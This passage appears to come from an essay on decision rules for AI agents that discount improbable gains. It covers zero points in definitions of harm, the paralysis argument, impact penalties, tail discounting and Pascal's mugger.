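so it pays when qpG is greater than c. For a price of 10 and a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,000, it pays if the operator has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being fooled. If the promised prize is a thousand times larger, a chance of about 1 in 100,000 is enough. An agent that correctly considers its operator hard to fool can therefore still fall for the promise itself.

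The person may also be unable to do the job. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car avoids a collision by steering into a safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob, less severely than the collision would have. The manufacturer had considered only hitting the fence or not intervening, because its standard assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to react. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without being hurt. The definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues propose shows where the two sides disagree but doesn't settle the dispute. An agent that used delegation as its zero point would have to judge whether Bob could have avoided injury.

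### Defaults in definitions of harm

Formal definitions of harm also need a default, but researchers disagree about whether it should be an action or a level of utility. Richens and colleagues use a default action but give no general method for choosing it. They liken the choice to deciding what to compare a treatment with in a medical trial. In one of their examples, a doctor fails to give the treatment that the guidelines require, and the patient dies. The default is to treat, so the doctor has harmed the patient. In another, a bystander with no duty of care does nothing, and the patient dies. Here the default is not to treat, so the bystander has only failed to help.

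If an agent's duties determined its default in this way, the grid controller would have to count the blackouts its precautions could prevent. Its employer could still change the zero point by changing the job description.

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent can never cause harm by taking the default action, even if it goes badly. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, this doesn't count as harm when following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about harm from the treatment, so the right comparison is with no treatment. The objection does apply to the dam, where doing nothing scored 0 even if the dam burst.

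With a default utility, no action is exempt. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the harm an action causes as

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the utility of the actual outcome, u′ is the utility of an outcome that an alternative action would have caused, and d is the default utility. If there are several such outcomes, they use the one that gives the greatest harm. If the actual utility is 30, an alternative would have given 80 and the default is 50, the harm is 20. Anything the alternative offered above the default is a missed benefit.

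If the default utility doesn't include the stranger's fortune, refusing his offer causes no harm, no matter how large he makes the prize. But a threatened loss falls below the default and would count in full, so an asymmetric discounter would give in to a large enough threat.

The default utility can also shift with custom. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so this does him no harm. But if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could include them. Withholding a tip may likewise harm a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for the default and consider this flexibility a strength, but it leaves an asymmetric discounter open to manipulation.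 A swindler can write that an inheritance already belongs to the agent's owner and will be released for a fee of 10. If the agent accepts the inheritance as the default, refusing to pay counts as an improbable loss instead of a forgone improbable gain.

The two approaches can give quite different results. For the two treatments with the same survival rate, Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once instead of using the outcome without treatment as the default. They find that the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%, while Richens and colleagues found 0% and 10%.

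*A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

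Suppose the hospital could add a human reading that costs 10 and would save the life of 1 patient in 5,000, with each life valued at 1,000,000. If an asymmetric discounter used the hospital's default, the extra reading would score about −10 and it would skip the reading. If it used the family's default, in which a person also reads the scan, skipping the reading would score about −190.

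## Would full weight on improbable harms leave the agent unable to act?

An agent that uses inaction as its zero point can end up doing nothing even when nobody is threatening it. Suppose an ordinary act has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a harm of 1 trillion and an equal chance of preventing a harm of the same size. For an expected utility maximiser, the two cancel out. Under the asymmetric rule, the agent ignores the chance of preventing the harm because it is an improbable gain, but counts the chance of causing it in full, which lowers the act's score by 1,000. If the act also brings an ordinary benefit of 5, it scores −995. Inaction scores 0, so the agent does nothing.

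| Zero | Option | Act would cause the harm | Act would prevent the harm | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Act | −1 trillion, in full | +1 trillion, ignored | +5 | −995 |
| Inaction | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial state | Act | −1 trillion, in full | +5 | +5 | −995 |
| Initial state | Do nothing | 0 | −1 trillion, in full | 0 | −1,000 |

If the initial state is the zero point, doing nothing is just as dangerous as acting, so the agent acts because of the ordinary benefit.

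Only improbable effects cause this paralysis. If the act had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the harm and the same chance of preventing it, the agent would count both chances and score the act at about 5, with inaction as the zero point.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, raise a similar problem for common-sense morality. Their argument has five steps:

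1. Everyday acts have enormous unforeseeable effects, good and bad.
2. You have no more reason to expect the harms from acting than from staying still, and the same goes for the benefits.
3. Harm you do counts for more than harm you allow, and for more than an equal benefit you provide.
4. When you are unsure what will happen, you should weigh each possibility by its probability.
5. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the ones you can foresee.

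It follows that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and conclude that anyone who accepts the third step must give something up.

The first step rests on how easily an act can change who is born. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting person will affect other people's lives, including when they conceive. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one new driver in 100 will be in a fatal accident. But your trip also prevents the births of other drivers, some of whom would have killed people.

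One could resist the third step by giving extra credit for doing good as well as extra blame for doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly hand it over, so doing the good yourself doesn't deserve that much extra credit.

They also imagine a box containing two enchanted dice. You get $1 for shaking it, and a low roll saves a life while a high roll kills someone. Under common-sense morality, you should leave the box alone. An asymmetric discounter that thought the odds were even would shake it, because neither result is improbable and the chance of saving a life cancels the chance of killing someone, leaving the $1.

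This makes the discounter much less vulnerable to the original argument than the people it was aimed at. Suppose the net long-run effect of a shopping trip follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000,000. For someone who gives net harm twice the weight of net benefit, the trip scores about −399,000. Under the cumulative rule, which ignores only the part of any gain above about 3,090,000 (the level the trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching), it scores about −277. The agent would still stay at home if the groceries were worth 5. A small chance of causing a much larger disaster would lower the score further, even if the trip were equally likely to prevent one.

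### Which replies could a decision rule use?

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several replies about what counts as doing harm. One is that you don't do a harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. But an arms dealer shouldn't sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if the dictator would otherwise buy them elsewhere. Another is that the chain of causes is too convoluted for you to count as doing the harm. But if you press a button on a box of millions of hidden mechanisms, knowing that a person in the front row will end up dead, you have killed that person. Neither reply would help an asymmetric discounter anyway, because such an agent compares outcomes regardless of how they come about.

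You can also do harm by staying still. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you don't move, you suffocate her. But with inaction as the zero point, doing nothing scores 0 by definition, so a designer could count this harm against inaction only by choosing a different null action.

Another reply is that people who owe their existence to an act can't complain that it made them worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many of the victims would have existed anyway, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owed their existence to the act. An agent that compares total utilities also ignores whether the people affected would have existed anyway.

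A decision rule could build on the reply that a shopping trip leaves nobody worse off in expectation. The agent would estimate how an act changes each person's prospects and disregard improbable harms if it worsened nobody's. Against this, MacAskill and Mogensen cite Frances Kamm's example of an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients than it would prevent. Buying the ambulance might improve everyone's chances of survival, but they think the community still shouldn't use it. A designer who agrees can't treat every harm as acceptable just because the act that risks it improves everyone's prospects.

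MacAskill and Mogensen propose avoiding paralysis by devoting your life to improving the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic, because the long-run effects then give you a reason to act. This solution fails for an agent that measures outcomes against inaction and ignores improbable gains but not improbable harms. The agent's own chance of preventing human extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 1,000, so it would ignore that gain while counting any chance that its efforts would backfire.

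### When each agent counts only its own difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) trace a related problem to wanting to make a difference rather than wanting the world to be better. They define the difference an act makes as the improvement over doing nothing. Many donors are averse to risk in this difference and, for instance, split their money between charities to be surer that some of it does good.

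Suppose a coin toss determines how good the world will be:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 either way |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 22, so B stochastically dominates A. Yet someone who scores an option by the expected square root of the difference it makes gives A 3.16 and B only 2.35, because B might make no difference.

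Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences can defeat a group's shared aim. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equivalent to 0.1 of a life, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Two safe projects therefore save a net 3.8 lives, while two risky ones are certain to save 4. But if Rio and Renzo are sufficiently averse to making no difference themselves, both choose the safe project.

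They add that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to very similar problems. The asymmetric rule can produce such a problem with just two agents. Suppose each manages a fund for the same charity and can make an investment that brings in 5. There are two possible market crashes, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. In one crash, the first agent's investment also loses a trillion and the second agent's gains a trillion. In the other, the reverse happens.

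| Who invests | First crash | Second crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent only | −1 trillion + 5 | +1 trillion + 5 | +5 |
| Second agent only | +1 trillion + 5 | −1 trillion + 5 | +5 |
| Both | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If both agents invest, the charity gains 10 whatever happens. But with inaction as the zero point, each agent counts its own possible loss and ignores its own possible gain, so it scores investing at −995, even if it knows the other agent will invest. Neither invests, and the charity gets nothing.

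If the initial state is the zero point, an agent that expects the other to invest scores investing at 10 and not investing at −995, so it invests. The two agents still have to coordinate, because neither would invest alone.

Measuring the difference the agents make together would also solve the problem, but it requires deciding who belongs to the group. Kosonen considers a version of the asteroid problem in which civilisations on many planets each face their own asteroid. If each civilisation considers only its own tiny chance of deflecting its asteroid, none tries. If they all count as one group, what we should do about our asteroid depends on how many distant civilisations face one too.

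Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may want to make a difference themselves because doing so gives their lives meaning. That motive might excuse a donor's caution, but the charity has no reason to want the same caution from the software managing its money.

### Why impact penalties can also stop an agent

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure in impact measures. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement can eventually change the weather. Almost any act then leads to a world very different from the one inaction would produce, so the agent does nothing to avoid a large penalty. This happens with both the plain and the stepwise inaction baselines.

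If the designer lowers the penalty's weight in fixed steps to get the agent to act, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. The problem is worst when actions the agent needs for many tasks, such as moving around, have large effects on the environment. It matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects.

An asymmetric discounter doesn't mind changing the weather unless the change makes things worse. Better forecasting makes an agent with an impact penalty more reluctant to act, because it can predict more of the changes it will cause. But an asymmetric discounter that could predict the results of an ordinary act would nearly always find that the act would neither cause nor prevent a disaster, and could go ahead.

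### What the remedies give up

One remedy is to count only foreseeable effects. Naiff and Goel recommend this for impact measures because even lifting a finger might change the weather, delay a conception and alter the course of history. The philosopher James Lenman holds a similar view about people's moral responsibilities.

MacAskill and Mogensen object that nobody has a suitable definition of "foreseeable". If only effects that are certain to happen count as foreseeable, the agent may recklessly endanger others. If effects above a fixed probability count, the size of the harm makes no difference. Suppose that pressing a button would bring you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. If you learn that it might instead kill a million people with the same probability, you should surely reconsider. But if the threshold falls as the harm grows,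 the largest harms will count as foreseeable even when they are improbable, and these are the harms that paralyse the agent.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* proposes a narrower idea of causation, in which you cause only what you make more likely. On this view, a woman's marriage may have caused her child's birth, but her old schoolteacher did not, even if the child would never have existed without the teacher. An agent using this test could ignore effects it had no reason to think its act made more likely. But it would also ignore some real dangers that nobody yet understands. Hans Jonas gave such dangers as one reason to heed warnings of catastrophe, so this remedy weakens the case for the asymmetry.

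A much lower threshold for losses would help only with the least likely harms. If the agent ignored losses with a probability below 1 in 100 million, it would ignore the 1-in-a-billion harm and act. But it would still reject an act with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000,000 and an equal chance of preventing one. The act would score −1,000 because the probability is low enough for the agent to ignore the gain but too high for it to ignore the loss. Only using the same threshold for gains and losses would close this gap, and that would remove the asymmetry.

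The lower threshold would also let the agent accept a 1-in-a-billion risk that had no matching benefit, so it would risk any harm, however large, to gain 5. If a million copies of the agent each took a thousand such risks independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

The most promising remedy is to cancel matched risks before discounting. For each level of utility, the agent would compare the chance of ending up below that level if it acts and if it does nothing. Only an increase in that chance from acting would count as a loss. In the first example, the chance of the trillion-unit harm is 1 in a billion either way, so the act scores 5. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that impact measures compare the probabilities of different states instead of two particular courses of events.

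Unlike averaging, this keeps the agent's protection against Pascal's mugger. Paying him still brings a likely loss of 10 and only an improbable increase in the chance of a fortune. The agent would also accept the free inspection by inspectors who sometimes damage a dam, since it halves the overall chance of a flood. But the agent still wouldn't pay for an inspection that only prevented an improbable flood.

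As with the stranger's threats, the risks of acting and of doing nothing have to match closely. In the first example, the agent does nothing if acting raises the chance of harm by more than half a percent of the original risk. If evidence is as coarse as Rethink Priorities argue, the agent could treat the two risks as equal unless it had good evidence of a difference, but it would then miss some real increases in danger.

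Cancelling also leaves out who gets hurt, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the treatment that harms nobody over the other one with the same survival rate.

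## Could the asymmetry do without a baseline?

The asymmetry can do without a baseline if the agent orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the very best. The agent then needs no zero point to separate gains from losses, so redescribing an offer can't turn an ignored gain into an averted loss. The agent also inspects the dam. But it gives in to improbable threats, and unrelated good fortune can change which outcomes it ignores.

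### Ignoring only the best tail

Beckstead and Thomas describe a symmetric rule called tail discounting. An outcome is in an option's right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below a threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. The agent compares options by their expected value, assuming that the outcome falls in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

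Like other symmetric rules, tail discounting neglects rare disasters. Beckstead and Thomas think ignoring improbable bad outcomes is especially hard to defend. An agent who ignores them would accept any catastrophe with a probability just below the threshold to avoid a trivial harm with a probability just above it. This is a reason to drop only the right tail (improbable gains) and keep the left (improbable catastrophes).

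In this one-sided version, the agent finds the highest utility that an option has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching. Call this the cap. The agent treats anything better as if it were worth only the cap:

score = expected value of min(U, cap)

As before, full expected utility breaks ties. The same score comes from a formula that Beckstead and Thomas use for the symmetric rule, in which each outcome x has the weight

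r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)

Under the one-sided rule, r(p) is 0 when p is below 0.001 and equals p otherwise. A worst outcome with a probability of 0.0001 therefore has a weight of r(1) − r(0.9999) = 0.0001, its full probability. A best outcome with the same probability has a weight of r(0.0001) − r(0) = 0.

Adding 1,000 to the utility of every outcome raises every cap and every score by 1,000, so the ranking stays the same. The swindler also gains nothing by entering the agent for a payout without asking. Leaving the entry in place has the same possible outcomes as paying, and cancelling has the same outcome as refusing, so the agent cancels.

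The one-sided tail discounter's buying and selling prices also agree. It won't pay 10 for a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,000, and it would sell that chance for 1. With inaction as the zero, an agent that won't pay 10 for the chance still won't sell it for less than about 1,000, because selling would give up an improbable fortune.

### Four cases without a zero

The table applies the one-sided rule to the offer, the threat, the dam and the rescue that succeeds 1 time in 2,000.

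| Case | Option | Likely outcome | Improbable outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Pay | −10 | +999,999,990, treated as −10 | −10 |
| Offer | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | Pay | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Threat | Refuse | 0 | −1,000,000,000, in full | −1,000 |
| Dam | Inspect | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Dam | Do nothing | 0 | −1,000,000, in full | −100 |
| Rescue | Attempt | −1,000,010 | −10, treated as −1,000,010 | −1,000,010 |
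| Rescue | Do nothing | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

The agent refuses the offer and inspects the dam, but it pays the stranger who threatens it and abandons the rescue.

The inaction baseline therefore caused both the neglect of the dam and the paralysis when the agent had equal chances of causing and preventing a disaster. Without a baseline, the agent acts, as it did when the initial state was its zero point. It also slows down for the parked van, whether it decides at home or on the road, because the possible outcomes are the same at both times.

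Discounting alone makes the agent abandon the rescue. An agent that measured from the initial state attempted it only because its zero was so high that even success counted as a loss, though a smaller one. An agent without a baseline still stops other people's long shots, for the same reason as one that measures from the initial state.

An agent gives in to threats because it counts improbable losses in full. The inaction baseline prevented this only because the default included the stranger's revenge.

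The money pump that Kosonen describes also still works. With the two tickets from the earlier example and a threshold of 0.02, the ticket for A scores −0.98 and the ticket for B −1. The agent still prefers B to A once the draw is over, so it will pay a small fee to stop itself from switching.

### When a fortune was already possible

Unrelated good prospects can raise the cap and so change which gains the agent ignores, as they can with an initial-state zero. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of inheriting 1,000,000,000. Refusing the mugger's offer then scores 10,000,000. Paying him 10 adds almost 1 in a million to the chance of being that rich, so paying scores about 10,000,980 and the agent pays.

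The cap still gives the agent some protection. If the mugger promises 1 trillion instead, the cap stays at about 1 billion, so the agent will pay no more than about 990. But for an agent that cares about the total amount of good in the universe, the cap could be enormous even before a mugger makes an offer.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory that avoids being swayed by tiny chances of enormous gains must depend on distant events in some way like this, as long as its preferences are transitive. Suppose a faraway galaxy, which the agent can't affect, has a 0.0009 chance of containing 1,000 happy lives. Option C would create a billion lives here in exactly the states where those distant lives exist. Option B would create 1,000 lives here in some other states, which have a total probability of 0.0002.

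| | Probability 0.0009 | Probability 0.0002 | Otherwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | |
| Galaxy and B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Galaxy and C | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided tail discounter chooses B, although C offers a million times as many lives with a higher probability. B raises the total chance of 1,000 lives to 0.0011, just above the threshold, while the chance of a good outcome under C stays below it. If the distant galaxy were certainly empty, both options would score 0 and the tie-break would favour C.

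With inaction as the zero, the galaxy cancels out, as the vaccine trial did. But Kosonen notes that a rule with this advantage must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. Suppose the agent holds ticket 7 in a raffle with 2,000 tickets and a prize of 1,000,000, and can exchange it for ticket 8, which has the same chance of winning 2,000,000. With inaction as the zero, exchanging loses 1,000,000 if 7 comes up and gains 2,000,000 if 8 does, but the rule ignores the gain because it is improbable. Exchanging therefore scores −500, so the agent keeps the worse ticket, whereas the one-sided tail discounter takes the better one.

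*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) explains why a discounter can't escape this dilemma. Separability is the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Separability and stochastic dominance together imply that a vastly larger number of lives can make up for a slightly lower chance of creating them. Enough of these trades, like the devil's, lead to a minute chance of an enormous good.

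Russell then shows that the two principles cannot both hold when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Lottery W, based on the St. Petersburg game, creates 2ⁿ lives with probability 1/2ⁿ. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W in different galaxies must be better than X and Y together.

But an extra coin flip can link the lotteries. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y then have the right odds, yet together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. Expected utility maximisers avoid this contradiction if they consider only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but discounters face the dilemma even then.

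### A fixed neutral level

Another way to avoid choosing a baseline for each decision is to suppose that some level of total value is objectively neutral. Kosonen calls the symmetric version of this rule absolutist stochastic discounting. In an asymmetric version, the agent would count everything below the neutral level in full and ignore only improbable levels above it.

A swindler couldn't move this zero by rewording an offer, but the agent's choice would depend on how good the world is overall. Suppose the disaster in the rescue case would reduce total value from 5,000,000 to 4,000,000. Preventing it would be an improbable gain above the neutral level, so the agent wouldn't try. If the disaster would instead reduce the total from −5,000,000 to −6,000,000, every outcome would be below neutral, so the attempt would be worth 490 after its cost and the agent would make it.

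If past value counts, the advice can again depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Kosonen notes that leaving out the past doesn't solve the problem, because value in distant places can still affect the total. An agent that believes total value is far below neutral would also count the mugger's whole promise and pay him.

### What every asymmetric rule gives up

Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, proposes two principles that help to distinguish the asymmetry from the choice of zero point. The first is that a ranking of options should stay the same if every outcome's utility changes by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive factor. The second is that the ranking should reverse if every utility changes sign. Goodsell uses these principles to evaluate gambles whose expected utility is undefined, in a framework that also assumes independence. A discounter must reject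 independence but could still accept either principle.

The mirror image of the mugger's offer is a near-certain gain of 10 with a 1-in-a-million chance of losing 999,999,990. By the second principle, an agent that refuses the original offer should accept its mirror image. A symmetric tail discounter accepts it because it ignores the improbable loss. A one-sided tail discounter counts that loss, values the mirror image at −990, and refuses both offers. Any rule that ignores improbable gains but not improbable losses breaks the second principle in some case like this.

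The asymmetry needn't violate the first principle. One-sided tail discounting satisfies it, because shifting or stretching all the utilities shifts or stretches every score in the same way. The rule requires only that the agent can tell which of two outcomes is better and by how much. A fixed neutral level violates the principle, because a shift can move an outcome from one side of that level to the other. An inaction baseline satisfies it if the default shifts along with everything else, but moving only the default can change the ranking.

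### Small changes to an uncertain future

Philosophers usually test these rules with a choice between a long shot and a certain outcome. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that this test is misleading, because real choices more often involve a small change to a prospect that is already uncertain. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one vote raises that chance slightly. The same is true of most efforts to prevent human extinction.

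Suppose the world has an even chance of a future worth 1,000,000,000 units of value, and giving up 10 units would raise that chance by 1 in a million. The one-sided tail discounter accepts this trade, because the outcome is far too likely to count as part of the tail and the increase adds 1,000 units of expected value. It refuses the same trade when the chance starts at zero. Tarsney finds the same limitation in the symmetric version, which gives no more protection than maximising expected value when the initial probability is middling.

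An agent that uses inaction as its zero point would refuse to pay in both cases, because its payment is very unlikely to change the outcome. Tarsney thinks people who worry about Pascal's mugger should want this consistency, but objects that what matters is how well things turn out, not how much difference the agent makes.

Tarsney also proves that an agent's preferences become circular if it is completely consistent in accepting near-certain gains despite a small chance of a large loss. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely states and the agent will receive 2,001 units in all of them. A trader offers to add 1 unit in every state and take 2,001 from the first. The next offer adds another unit in every state and takes 2,001 from the second, and so on. Each exchange brings a near-certain gain of 1 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 2,000. An agent that always prefers the near-certain gain accepts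 every offer and ends up with 2,000 units in every state, even though it would rather have the original 2,001.

The one-sided tail discounter declines the first exchange because it counts the improbable loss. A fixed baseline also prevents the circle, as it does with the three tuberculosis treatments. But if the zero point is stepwise inaction, the trader can set up each exchange to happen unless the agent objects. Objecting then means giving up 1 for an improbable gain, which the agent ignores, so it lets all 2,000 exchanges go through.

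### Letting background uncertainty decide

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a theory with neither a zero point nor a probability threshold. An agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. This seems far too permissive. If the options are to do nothing or to take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, neither dominates the other, so the agent may choose either.

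But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world and doesn't know how much there is already. For any total x, the gamble raises the world's total to at least x if the existing total is up to 2 short of x and the gamble succeeds. It drops the total below x if the existing total is less than 1 above x and the gamble fails. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the first is more likely than the second for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing and the agent must take it.

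Tarsney illustrates this with an agent who is 95% sure the existing total is within 500 lives of some central estimate, with probabilities falling off exponentially on both sides. If the gamble has a 0.5 chance of causing one death, its expected value is positive when the chance of saving two lives is above 0.25. The gamble becomes compulsory when that chance reaches about 0.25226. Long shots become compulsory only when the uncertainty is much wider, and moving the central estimate makes no difference.

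With a distribution of the same shape, the agent must inspect the dam once the 95% range is wider than about ±300,000. It must accept the mugger's offer and give in to the stranger's threat only once the range reaches about ±30 million. Between those widths, it must inspect the dam but may refuse both strangers, although it treats gains and losses alike.

These limits depend on the price divided by the probability. If a dam had a 1 in 10 million chance of failing, a 10-unit inspection would become compulsory only when the range reached about ±300 million, and by then the agent would also have to pay both strangers. Tarsney considers ±500 lives implausibly narrow for anyone who cares about all the value in the world. An agent that is unsure how much life exists in other galaxies could easily have a range wider than ±30 million already.
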